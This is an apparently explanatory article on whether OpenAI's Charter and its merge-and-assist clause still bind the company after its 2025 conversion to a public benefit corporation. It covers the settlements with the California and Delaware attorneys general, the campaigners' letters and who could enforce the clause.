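# Does OpenAI's Charter still bind it after the 2025 restructuring? The dispute over the merge-and-assist clause

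## What the Charter promised and what gave it legal force, 2018 to 2023

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"), whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In April 2018 it published a short statement of principles called the Charter (Willison, 2026). In it, OpenAI promised that if another suitable project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. Former employees, advocates, lawyers and state officials disagree about whether the promise still binds OpenAI.

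The Charter had more legal backing than an ordinary statement of values on a company's website, which usually doesn't bind the company and can be rewritten at any time. The contract that governed OpenAI's for-profit company referred to the Charter by name and ranked its principles above profit, and the attorneys general of two states oversaw the charity that ran the company.

### The clause and its conditions

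The merge-and-assist clause appears under the heading "Long-term safety". OpenAI says there that it fears the late stages of AGI development will become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". Advocates also call the clause "stop-and-assist", which is closer to the text because the Charter doesn't mention a merger. The name "merge-and-assist" goes back to March 2019, when OpenAI (2019), citing the Charter, said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received reduced payouts or none.

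The Charter does not define "value-aligned". The term presumably means that the other project wants AGI to benefit everyone. But the Charter also has principles about avoiding concentrated power and cooperating with other institutions, and OpenAI could demand that a rival share those too. A strict enough reading would rule out every commercial laboratory. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former employees, academics and advocacy groups who opposed the restructuring, urged the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI regards the other leading AI companies as not mission-aligned, and if so why.

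"Safety-conscious" is a weaker requirement than "safe". It describes how a project behaves, and the Charter names no test or audit for judging that behaviour. "Project" is broad enough to cover a government programme as well as a company.

Whether a project is "close to building AGI" depends first on what AGI is. The Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but gives no way to measure this. Its example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is a forecast, and one honest director could put a rival's chance at 30 per cent while another put it at 60. The Charter also presents the example only as what a "typical" triggering condition "might be", so an estimate of 51 per cent would not automatically trigger the commitment.

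The phrase "before we do" in the merge-and-assist clause has two possible readings. It could mean that a rival must come close to building AGI while OpenAI is still some way off, or only that the rival looks likely to finish first, even if OpenAI is just behind. The second reading fits the clause's stated purpose better, because time for safety runs out in a close race, and under the first reading the clause would not apply to one.

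The Charter also does not specify who decides whether a competitor qualifies. By default OpenAI would decide, and it would have strong commercial reasons to find that the competitor did not. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computing power. OpenAI left such specifics to "case-by-case agreements", which would require the rival's consent. If the rival refused help, only the duty to stop competing would remain, and the Charter does not specify whether that means ending the training of new models, withdrawing products or something milder.

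All this makes the clause poor contract drafting, but it still rules out the view that OpenAI must reach AGI first whatever the circumstances. OpenAI would plainly be breaking its word if it admitted that a rival had met the conditions but kept competing with that rival.

The Charter's next principle is in tension with the merge-and-assist clause. It says that to be effective, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. OpenAI (2025) quoted this principle directly after the mission when it defended its restructuring to California's attorney general in May 2025. Not for Private Gain reconciles the principle with the clause by treating the building of AGI as a means. On its reading, OpenAI should try to build AGI, and the clause describes a situation in which trying would harm the mission. The Charter's opening supports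 that reading, since OpenAI says there that it will consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". But the Charter does not rank its principles, so a board that wanted to keep competing could cite the one about staying on the cutting edge.

OpenAI's leaders in those years spoke as if the mission mattered more than winning. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the Charter in December 2018 as a list of things OpenAI would not do for any amount of money, which it published "so the public would hold us accountable to that". Greg Brockman, a co-founder and later its president, said on a podcast in April 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In March 2023 Altman still listed the freedom to stop competing and assist another organisation as a benefit of nonprofit control. Not for Private Gain collected these remarks, partly because they might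 count as evidence in court. Delaware judges consider outside evidence of what a charity's founding document means only if the document is ambiguous, while California judges may consider it whenever the words can reasonably bear the proposed meaning.

### How the 2019 structure tied the company to the Charter

By early 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing, more than it could raise in donations. It created a for-profit company under the nonprofit, at first a limited partnership called OpenAI LP and later a limited liability company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

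The Charter gained legal force through the company's operating agreement, its contract with investors. Under the agreement, as Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes it in a follow-up letter of May 2025, the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reads this as a legally binding obligation on the people who manage the company. That reading is correct, but the clause only settles conflicts between the Charter and profit, not conflicts between the promise to assist and the principle of staying at the cutting edge, both of which outrank profit. It would have given managers a strong defense if investors sued them for helping a rival at investors' expense, but it did not clearly require them to help rather than keep racing. The full agreement has never been public, so outsiders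 cannot check whether other provisions went further.

Investors and employees also each signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", according to OpenAI's 2019 announcement. Large purple boxes at the top of the paperwork made the same point. The investors' agreements also included advice to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", as ProMarket recounts, and allowed the company to reinvest all its cash without paying anything out. Investors therefore had little basis for claiming surprise if OpenAI later gave up its lead to honor the Charter.

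The nonprofit also had control through OpenAI GP LLC, a wholly owned entity with the power to manage the for-profit company. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the business, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Assisting a competitor would seem to be a clear case of such a conflict, so the decision would have fallen to the directors without stakes.

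In the same announcement, OpenAI said that it was committed "legally and personally" to its mission, but that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". It thus made a permanent commitment to the mission while leaving open the possibility of changing the structure that gave the Charter its force.

Microsoft's investment in July 2019 may have weakened the clause. Brockman saw no tension, telling Fortune (2019) that if licensing some technology short of AGI went against the mission, "we won't do it". According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, keeping the clause was the chief safety demand of Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI. As the deal closed, he reportedly found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. The account draws on Amodei's own notes, and he now runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. If the account is accurate,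 OpenAI could not merge with another project, the most complete form of assistance, without the consent of an investor whose interests were supposed to rank below the Charter. OpenAI could still have stopped competing or helped in other ways.

### Who could enforce it

The Charter says "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that OpenAI is obliged to act for humanity's benefit. That duty would mean little in court if nobody could sue on humanity's behalf, and a charity has no shareholders to sue its directors. State attorneys general can sue instead. Delaware's has authority because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and California's because the nonprofit holds its charitable assets there.

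The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Not for Private Gain relies on it for the rule that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond their powers. In California, the attorney general can even sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes, as the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out in a letter urging an investigation of OpenAI. Since the nonprofit managed the company, oversight of the nonprofit's board also covered the company's actions. Altman described a similar chain of duties to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, saying that directors had to further the mission and that the for-profit subsidiary was subject to it.

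An attorney general, though, enforces the charitable purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, its legal founding document. That purpose is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and not "the private gain of any person". The merge-and-assist clause is in the Charter, not the certificate. To make OpenAI help a rival, an attorney general would have had to argue that continuing to race threatened the purpose, using the Charter as evidence of what OpenAI believed the purpose required. Such a case could be made, but it would have been hard to win against a board that had considered the rival in good faith and judged it not to be value-aligned.

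A standard PBC offers much less. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects, and the stated public benefit, with none taking priority. When OpenAI (2025) announced its revised plan that May, it described the form as one that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". Directors could therefore defend either helping a rival or refusing to help as a fair balance.

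Only shareholders with large enough holdings can go to court over how the directors struck that balance. According to the letter Not For Private Gain, there is no reported case of a shareholder doing so in the more than ten years since Delaware passed its PBC law. Attorneys general have no direct authority over a PBC board that puts profit ahead of purpose, unless there is criminal activity. The letter's signatories were campaigning against OpenAI's plan, but they included Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book on PBCs. Brockman had made a similar point on OpenAI's behalf in March 2019. Asked why OpenAI had not become a PBC, he replied that it needed custom rules, including "Fiduciary duty to the charter".

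Holding most of the votes in a PBC does not by itself let a nonprofit change the duties of the company's directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* page says the nonprofit has always controlled the for-profit, which is true in a sense, but "control" covers two arrangements. Before the restructuring the nonprofit managed the company, whereas a controlling shareholder ordinarily elects directors and votes on major transactions. Directors elected by the nonprofit owe the same balancing duty as those elected by investors, and so would anyone who replaced them. A company can change this default in its certificate of incorporation, which is what the campaigners asked OpenAI to do.

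### The approach to Anthropic, November 2023

OpenAI came closest to merging with a competitor after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Within days, Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported that the board had approached Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about merging the two companies as part of an effort to persuade him to take Altman's job. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people briefed on the matter who gave the same account and added that Amodei had declined both the job and the merger.

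Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, later confirmed the talks under oath. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalls a call that weekend on which Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement about a merger but raised practical obstacles. The discussions were "extremely" brief. Sutskever opposed the idea, remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and named Helen Toner as the most supportive.

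In a public reply, Toner denied having set up the call and disagreed that the other directors had favoured a merger (quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*). Testifying at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since one can consider a merger without supporting it. It is less certain who made first contact. Sutskever did not know, and the contemporary reports, which rest on unnamed sources, point to OpenAI's board.

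There is no sign that anyone invoked the merge-and-assist clause, and neither Sutskever's testimony about the call nor Toner's reported remarks mention it. Asked why a merger was unwelcome, Sutskever answered, "I just didn't want to." The circumstances do not fit the clause either. The board needed a chief executive, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it had judged Anthropic to be closer to AGI. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Toner's explanation of the firing was about trust and putting the mission first, not AI safety.

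The directors still had every formal power the 2019 documents gave them, but most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back in less than five days. Sutskever, Toner and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats.

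## The campaign to keep the clause, December 2024 to October 2025

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the existing company for shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI (2024) said the main reason was the need to raise more money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. Now, it said, major companies were investing hundreds of billions, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

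The announcement did not mention the Charter. Under the plan, the board with a duty to put the mission first would no longer run the company competing with rivals, so it would have no competing work of its own to stop. OpenAI also complained that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The merge-and-assist clause depended on that restriction, since ending competition to help a rival could cost investors most of their investment.

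Former staff objected within a day. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, saw "red flags" and feared that the PBC would turn into a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs its competitor xAI, was already suing to stop the change. The advocacy group Encode asked to file a brief supporting that part of his case on the day of the announcement, in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024). The judge accepted the brief, but in March 2025 she declined to block the restructuring before trial.

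### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file a brief in *Musk v. Altman*. They had worked at the company between 2018 and 2024, most of them on AI safety or policy. They argued that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" by giving up its controlling role (NBC San Diego, *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*).

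Former employees said that OpenAI had used its structure to recruit them. At a company-wide meeting in late 2020, Altman called the nonprofit's governance "critical" to putting safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term financial gain, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some recruits turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit's oversight. If these accounts are right, OpenAI benefited from its promises, which makes it harder to dismiss the Charter as mere aspiration.

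The former employees argued that a restructured OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to stop competing and start assisting, because shareholders who controlled the company would want it to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". This was a good argument against the December plan, since the clause applies when a rival is pulling ahead, which is also when shareholders have most reason to demand a bigger effort. But the old structure had a milder form of the same problem. Employees and investors already held valuable stakes, and in November 2023 the employees had shown how much pressure they could put on the board, though the directors had a legal duty to resist it.

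One of the twelve, Todor Markov, attached a three-page declaration that attacked Altman personally. Departing staff had been losing their equity unless they signed agreements never to disparage the company. Altman denied knowing about this, and documents with his signature later surfaced. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who was probably insincere about the Charter too, and that OpenAI had used it as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic people.

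This is an inference from a different episode, which concerned exit agreements rather than a decision about a rival. Markov had also moved to Anthropic, which could gain if OpenAI stumbled. But he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

The declaration is also hard to reconcile with the brief, in which the twelve called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard". Markov wrote in the declaration that the Charter had provided "no real check on OpenAI's growth and its pursuit of AGI". If the Charter had never constrained OpenAI, the restructuring would remove little protection. The two positions are consistent only if the safeguard consisted of powers that a more determined board could still have used.

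OpenAI replied that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", that the mission would stay the same, and that Anthropic and xAI were PBCs too. None of this answers the point about the clause, which is in the Charter and could be dropped without changing a word of the mission. A company can sincerely want AGI to benefit everyone while believing that it should build AGI itself.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. In a footnote to her order on motions to dismiss parts of the case, which *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* reproduces, she wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues before her. So she did not rule on whether the Charter bound OpenAI or whether the former employees had described it correctly. The timing probably hurt them, because their brief addressed whether to halt the restructuring, which she had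 already decided. Encode's brief on the same question had arrived while she was still deciding it.

### The April letter and the argument from China

Michael Dorff, the PBC scholar, told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, that only Musk's lawsuit or the attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit's mission, and that the lawsuit would produce no verdict in 2025. He was one of more than 30 people and groups who signed the first Not for Private Gain letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The letter, dated 17 April and published on 23 April, also went to the nonprofit's board, Fortune reported.

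The signatories listed the clause as one of six safeguards at risk, along with the caps on investors' profits and the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI OpenAI built. They marked its fate under the December plan as "Unknown" because OpenAI had not said whether the PBC would honour the Charter. They wanted the attorneys general to ask whether it would "recommit", and to make sure that OpenAI kept the promise. Not For Private Gain warned that the PBC could "easily abandon" a voluntary commitment later without any reason connected to the mission.

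OpenAI's case at this stage rested on competition. It had told the court in Musk's lawsuit that every significant competitor could offer ordinary shares, which mattered to investors committing billions and to the researchers it wanted to hire. The signatories accepted that this might be relevant, but replied that staying competitive serves the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI gets to AGI first. They cited reports of rushed safety tests and of a broken promise to give a safety team 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. They believed OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in the nonprofit's duty to the public, which OpenAI was proposing to remove.

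They also did not think that a richer charity would make up for the loss. They compared OpenAI's nonprofit to a hypothetical nonprofit for the safe use of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The comparison suits the clause well, because enough money would let OpenAI's nonprofit fund a great deal of safety research but would not let it take OpenAI out of a race.

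The signatories expected OpenAI to answer that an American company must reach AGI before a Chinese one. OpenAI had already told the White House's science office that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. They wrote that if this was the worry, "the solution might not be to compete but to assist". OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American developer or to the government.

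This shows that the China argument doesn't by itself justify OpenAI in racing other American companies, but not that merging their efforts would work better. Competition among American laboratories may speed all of them up, and pooling everything in one of them would conflict with the Charter's principle against concentrating power. The proposal also changes the purpose of assistance, because the clause is meant to buy time for safety, while a national effort to beat China would presumably use the extra resources to go faster. The signatories were careful to call the clause only "a related scenario".

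### What OpenAI changed in May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI dropped the most contested part of its plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC. OpenAI again did not mention the Charter and attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. It kept the rest of the plan and confirmed that it would remove the caps on investors' profits. Altman told employees that serving everyone who wanted AI currently required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

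OpenAI gave more detail on 15 May in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Its lawyers were answering a petition from a separate coalition of Californian nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, so they did not need to address Not for Private Gain's question about recommitting to the clause, and they did not. They promised that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason, and that the PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. They also acknowledged that those directors would have the usual balancing duty.

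The nonprofit's new powers weakened but did not settle the former employees' argument, which had assumed that ordinary shareholders would control the company. In its second letter, also in May, Not For Private Gain asked for a certificate of incorporation stating that the PBC's directors and officers owed their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of every other interest. To make that duty enforceable, it asked for either contractual powers for the nonprofit at least as strong as those in the operating agreement or an independent enforcement system written into the certificate. The letter still marked the clause's fate as "Unknown".

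The power to remove directors met one of these requests. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that Tyler Whitmer, one of the letter's organisers, was glad of this power but called it "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit then had. The request about duties mattered more for the clause. If the nonprofit became convinced that Anthropic was value-aligned and close to AGI, it could dismiss PBC directors who refused to stop competing, but their replacements would owe the same balancing duty. If the directors' primary duty were to the Charter, those who wanted to keep competing could no longer cite shareholders' losses, only the Charter's principle about the cutting edge.

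OpenAI needed capital, and this bears on the clause because a laboratory that has fallen far behind has little to offer a rival and gives up nothing by ceasing to compete. Investors had also set deadlines. According to Obsolete, OpenAI might have to return as much as $20 billion of its latest $40 billion funding round if it did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the old structure. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* contrasts this with an earlier report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but both can be true, since some investors may decline a round that others oversubscribe.

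But OpenAI never explained why issuing ordinary shares required it to leave the clause in doubt. The most likely explanation is that a share is worth less if the company may one day have to hand its lead to a competitor. Investors had accepted that risk in writing since 2019, though in much smaller rounds. When OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, the finance chief of SoftBank, its largest new investor, said that "nothing has really changed". SoftBank may have been more tolerant of nonprofit control than OpenAI had expected, or it may have thought, as the campaigners feared, that this kind of control would not cost it much.

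In the same letter, the lawyers described rivals in a way that would make the clause very hard to trigger. They warned of "for-profit AI companies with no charitable commitment" to AGI that benefits everyone, gave xAI, Meta and Google as examples, and described xAI as a PBC without a charitable mission. By that standard even Anthropic, also a PBC, might not count as value-aligned. Yet in December OpenAI had cited "vigorous innovation on safety" in the industry as a sign that its leadership could inspire other organisations "to advance the mission too", which makes those organisations sound value-aligned. OpenAI did not reconcile the two descriptions, and it did not need to while nobody with authority was asking it to apply the clause.

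### One dominant effort or many

Altman's letter of 5 May contained one argument that could be turned against the clause. The capped-profit structure, he wrote, "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He was talking about the profit caps. If one company were to capture most of the wealth that AGI creates, it makes sense to limit what its investors can keep, and competition makes such a windfall less likely. (It also makes the caps less of a burden, so the investors who wanted them gone presumably still thought a windfall possible.)

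The argument mostly supports the opposite conclusion when applied to the clause, which was meant to prevent a race. A single dominant developer has no one to race and can take its time, but each strong competitor adds to the pressure to skip a test or release early. Each also makes it more likely that someone other than OpenAI will get close to AGI first. The situation the clause describes is therefore more likely in Altman's world of many companies than in a world with one dominant developer, which he thought had passed.

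OpenAI can achieve less by standing down alone when the field is crowded. Suppose a careful rival is three months ahead of OpenAI and a year ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI stops, the rival's lead grows from three months to a year, and it can use the extra time for safety work without losing first place. If four other companies are level with OpenAI, its withdrawal adds almost nothing to the rival's lead, and one of the four may be less careful than OpenAI would have been. Assistance would then matter more than withdrawal, because OpenAI's staff and computing power could still lengthen that lead. The clause also doesn't cover what happens if two projects qualify at once, since it refers only to "this project".

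The existence of many AGI companies strengthens the reason for the clause but makes a promise by one company less effective. That would be a good argument for several laboratories to agree in advance to stand down together, but it is a poor argument for dropping the promise. OpenAI did not make that argument in its public plans or its letter to California.

The campaign continued in August 2025, when more than 100 people and organisations, including Helen Toner and nine former OpenAI team members, signed an open letter asking the company seven questions. According to Encode (2025), one concerned OpenAI's commitment to the Charter. OpenAI partly answered it in October, when it agreed with California's attorney general that the PBC would publish the Charter.

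## The October 2025 settlement: what the legal documents require

In late October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. California's conditions are in a memorandum that the state and the nonprofit agreed on 27 October (the California memorandum). Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection of 28 October (the Delaware statement), the day OpenAI filed the certificate of incorporation of its new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general made the Charter part of the deal, but the deal clearly requires OpenAI only to publish it. The merge-and-assist clause is not in the certificate, and neither state specified what should happen if a rival met the clause's conditions.

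### The wording on the Charter

Under paragraph 4 of the memorandum, which a deputy signed for the California Attorney General (2025), the PBC "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This requires the PBC to publish the Charter, but a court reading the sentence narrowly could treat the clause about principles as a description of the document rather than a second duty.

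But the paragraph is one of the memorandum's "Representations". At the end of the memorandum, the attorney general relies on these representations, "which OpenAI has asserted to be true and accurate". OpenAI therefore told California that the PBC would use the Charter's principles. If OpenAI never meant the PBC to do so, the state could argue that it dropped its objection because of a false statement. This is an inference from the memorandum's structure, and the argument would be stronger against a company that had abandoned the Charter altogether than against one that had misjudged a single rival.

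Delaware's language sounds stronger. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter among the commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured, and a company can publish principles without using them. But that wording comes from a press announcement, and the Delaware statement itself is probably closer to California's wording. In a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) cites the matching paragraphs of the two documents together. It describes the condition in one place as a duty to "adopt" the Charter and in another as a duty to publish it.

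The certificate of incorporation, which Obsolete obtained and posted online (*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*), names the mission as the PBC's public benefit but does not mention the Charter. In May, the campaigners had asked for a certificate that made advancing the mission the directors' primary duty. The old operating agreement ranked the Charter's principles above profit, but the certificate has no such provision.

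### Where the mission still comes first

The mission used to take priority in everything the company did. The certificate now limits that priority to "safety and security issues", on which the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On everything else, they have the ordinary balancing duty. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) regretted that the rule did not extend to other areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

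The certificate does not define "safety and security issues". According to the memorandum, they include every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role. The committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board, can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Under the memorandum, a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC is also to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority.

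Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who helped organise the Not for Private Gain letters, saw at least an argument that the committee decides for itself what falls within its remit, which would let it treat a race with a rival as a safety issue. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview recorded on 4 November 2025, he also said that leaving the work to "four volunteer corporate directors" without staff would be "a big failure mode". The committee had four part-time members: a machine-learning professor (Zico Kolter, the chair), a technology founder, a retired general and a former president of Sony.

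A rule that directors may consider only the mission protects safety only as far as the mission does, and OpenAI's current mission statement does not mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, traced the wording through the nonprofit's tax filings. In the 2022 and 2023 filings, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 filing, released in November 2025, it is only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed the change, thought it would now be hard to hold either board accountable for safety.

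The edit probably changed little in law, because a charity's purpose comes from its certificate of incorporation and not from its tax return. The nonprofit's 2020 certificate, which 80,000 Hours quotes, already had the formula about benefiting all of humanity. It adds that the nonprofit "may also" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology", which is a permission and not a duty. (Delaware's announcement is more generous, and treats safe development as one of the ways in which OpenAI pursues the mission.)

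Ebrahim's worry is still reasonable. A director who may consider only the benefit to humanity can't object that helping a rival would cost investors money, but can still argue that humanity will be better off if OpenAI finishes first. The Charter gives a reason to doubt this, so the less the mission covers safety, the more it matters whether directors must read the two together.

### Three views of the clause

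Some of the people who followed the negotiations think the clause binds OpenAI through the attorneys general. The summary that 80,000 Hours published with Whitmer's interview says the Charter, including the clause, "remains binding". The best argument for this view is that two states withdrew their objections in return for OpenAI's commitments, and OpenAI cannot end the California memorandum without the state's written consent. The attorneys general also enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission, and they could use the Charter to judge what that duty requires.

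A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the charter had mattered to the office and was one of the "key concessions" Delaware had won. Not For Private Gain takes this to mean the OpenAI Charter, the natural reading if the question was about OpenAI's principles. But Delaware lawyers also call a certificate of incorporation a "charter", and the new certificate also contained a major concession. Even if the campaigners' reading is right, the remark shows that Delaware cared about the document but doesn't show that it had decided how to enforce the merge-and-assist clause.

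The campaigners were more cautious in November 2025. They called the Charter's adoption "an important concession" and wrote that OpenAI had "re-committed" to stop competing and start assisting. But they said the commitment would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate, and it was not. The other conditions support their view. The states had the rule on safety decisions written into the certificate, the committee's approval right written into a contract, and the power to appoint directors attached to a special class of shares, but for the Charter they accepted publication.

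This second view fits the documents best, although it slightly understates what the states obtained. A promise to an attorney general can be enforceable even if it is not in a company's certificate. But the nonprofit made this promise, and the memorandum does not name the PBC as a party, so a state would probably have to sue the nonprofit for failing to make the PBC keep it. The state would have a strong case only if the PBC took the Charter down.

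Public Citizen thinks the wording hardly matters. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since nothing showed that it had ever made the business follow its values. The nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but his return within five days supports the broader point. A commentary in Fortune (2026) made the opposite complaint, warning investors that the nonprofit had almost complete control over who sits on the PBC's board, and sole authority over safety decisions that nobody had defined. Weissman and the commentary can both be right, because the nonprofit could have extensive powers on paper and still not use them.

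### If a rival met the conditions

Suppose another American laboratory expects to build AGI within eighteen months. OpenAI is some way behind, and its directors agree that the other laboratory is value-aligned and safety-conscious and has a 60 per cent chance of success. None of the documents covers this case, so the answers below are inferences from their wording.

The directors would first have to decide whether their response was a safety issue or a business decision. The clause is meant to avoid a race that leaves no time for precautions, which suggests a safety issue. The rule on safety decisions also covers "issues" across the whole OpenAI enterprise, not just tests of particular models. But leaving a market and reassigning staff are ordinary business for a company's board, and the committee's remit is "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. Whether to keep competing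 looks like a safety issue, while the price of a licence or the choice of engineers to lend looks commercial. Directors who wanted to keep competing could call the whole matter corporate strategy and weigh shareholders' losses against stopping.

What approval OpenAI needed would depend on what it did for the rival:

| Response | Could the committee order it? | Would the PBC need the nonprofit's written approval? | Would California get 21 days' notice? |
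|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back a new model | Yes | No | No |
| Stop training new models | Possibly, through its approval right | No | No |
| Share research or lend staff | No such power listed | Probably not | No |
| Sell a large part of its computing equipment | No such power listed | Yes, if the assets are material | Not for the sale alone |
| Merge into the rival | No such power listed | Almost certainly | Yes, if control of the PBC changes |

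The approval rule covers "any sale of material assets" and any "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in investment contracts usually includes a merger or the sale of the company. Lending engineers is not a sale, and a gift arguably isn't one either. The rule lets the nonprofit veto a deal the PBC wants, but not force a deal on it. The committee's listed powers have the same limit, so it could make OpenAI partly stop competing with another project but could not make it assist that project.

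The nonprofit has two ways around this. Its board could replace the PBC's directors with people willing to help the rival. It could also use paragraph 13 of the memorandum, which requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the research, technology and staff it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. In principle, the nonprofit could ask for researchers and assign them to the rival's safety problems. It would have more trouble passing on OpenAI's technology, because any access must preserve the value of the intellectual property.

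Either route would depend on directors who sat on both boards. When the restructuring closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter was also on the PBC's board, and the states required only one more nonprofit director without a PBC seat within a year. The same people could owe a duty to the mission alone at a nonprofit meeting and a duty to balance it against profit at a PBC meeting. To address this, the memorandum requires annual training from the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Todor Markov, one of the former employees who had tried to join Musk's case, told Obsolete that the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission somewhat reduced the problem because the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

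Shareholders would find it difficult to remove directors who favoured helping. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26 per cent of the shares after the restructuring and Microsoft about 27 per cent. If votes are proportional to shares and the nonprofit opposed a removal, roughly nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it, so it could not pass without Microsoft. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement. Investors would have more influence by refusing to put in new money.

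If OpenAI stopped competing with the rival, Microsoft could weaken the effect by using OpenAI's models to compete. Under the terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032 and could develop AGI products independently.

### Who could sue

If OpenAI's directors admitted that the rival qualified but kept competing with it, the attorneys general would be the most likely to sue. California could take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which both sides accepted in advance. Delaware's attorney general could sue the nonprofit's directors for breaching their duty to the mission, most naturally in the state's Court of Chancery, which specialises in disputes about how companies are run. Not For Private Gain argues that a state could intervene if the nonprofit's directors failed to remove PBC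 directors who were undermining the mission. A claim on that ground would probably be the strongest.

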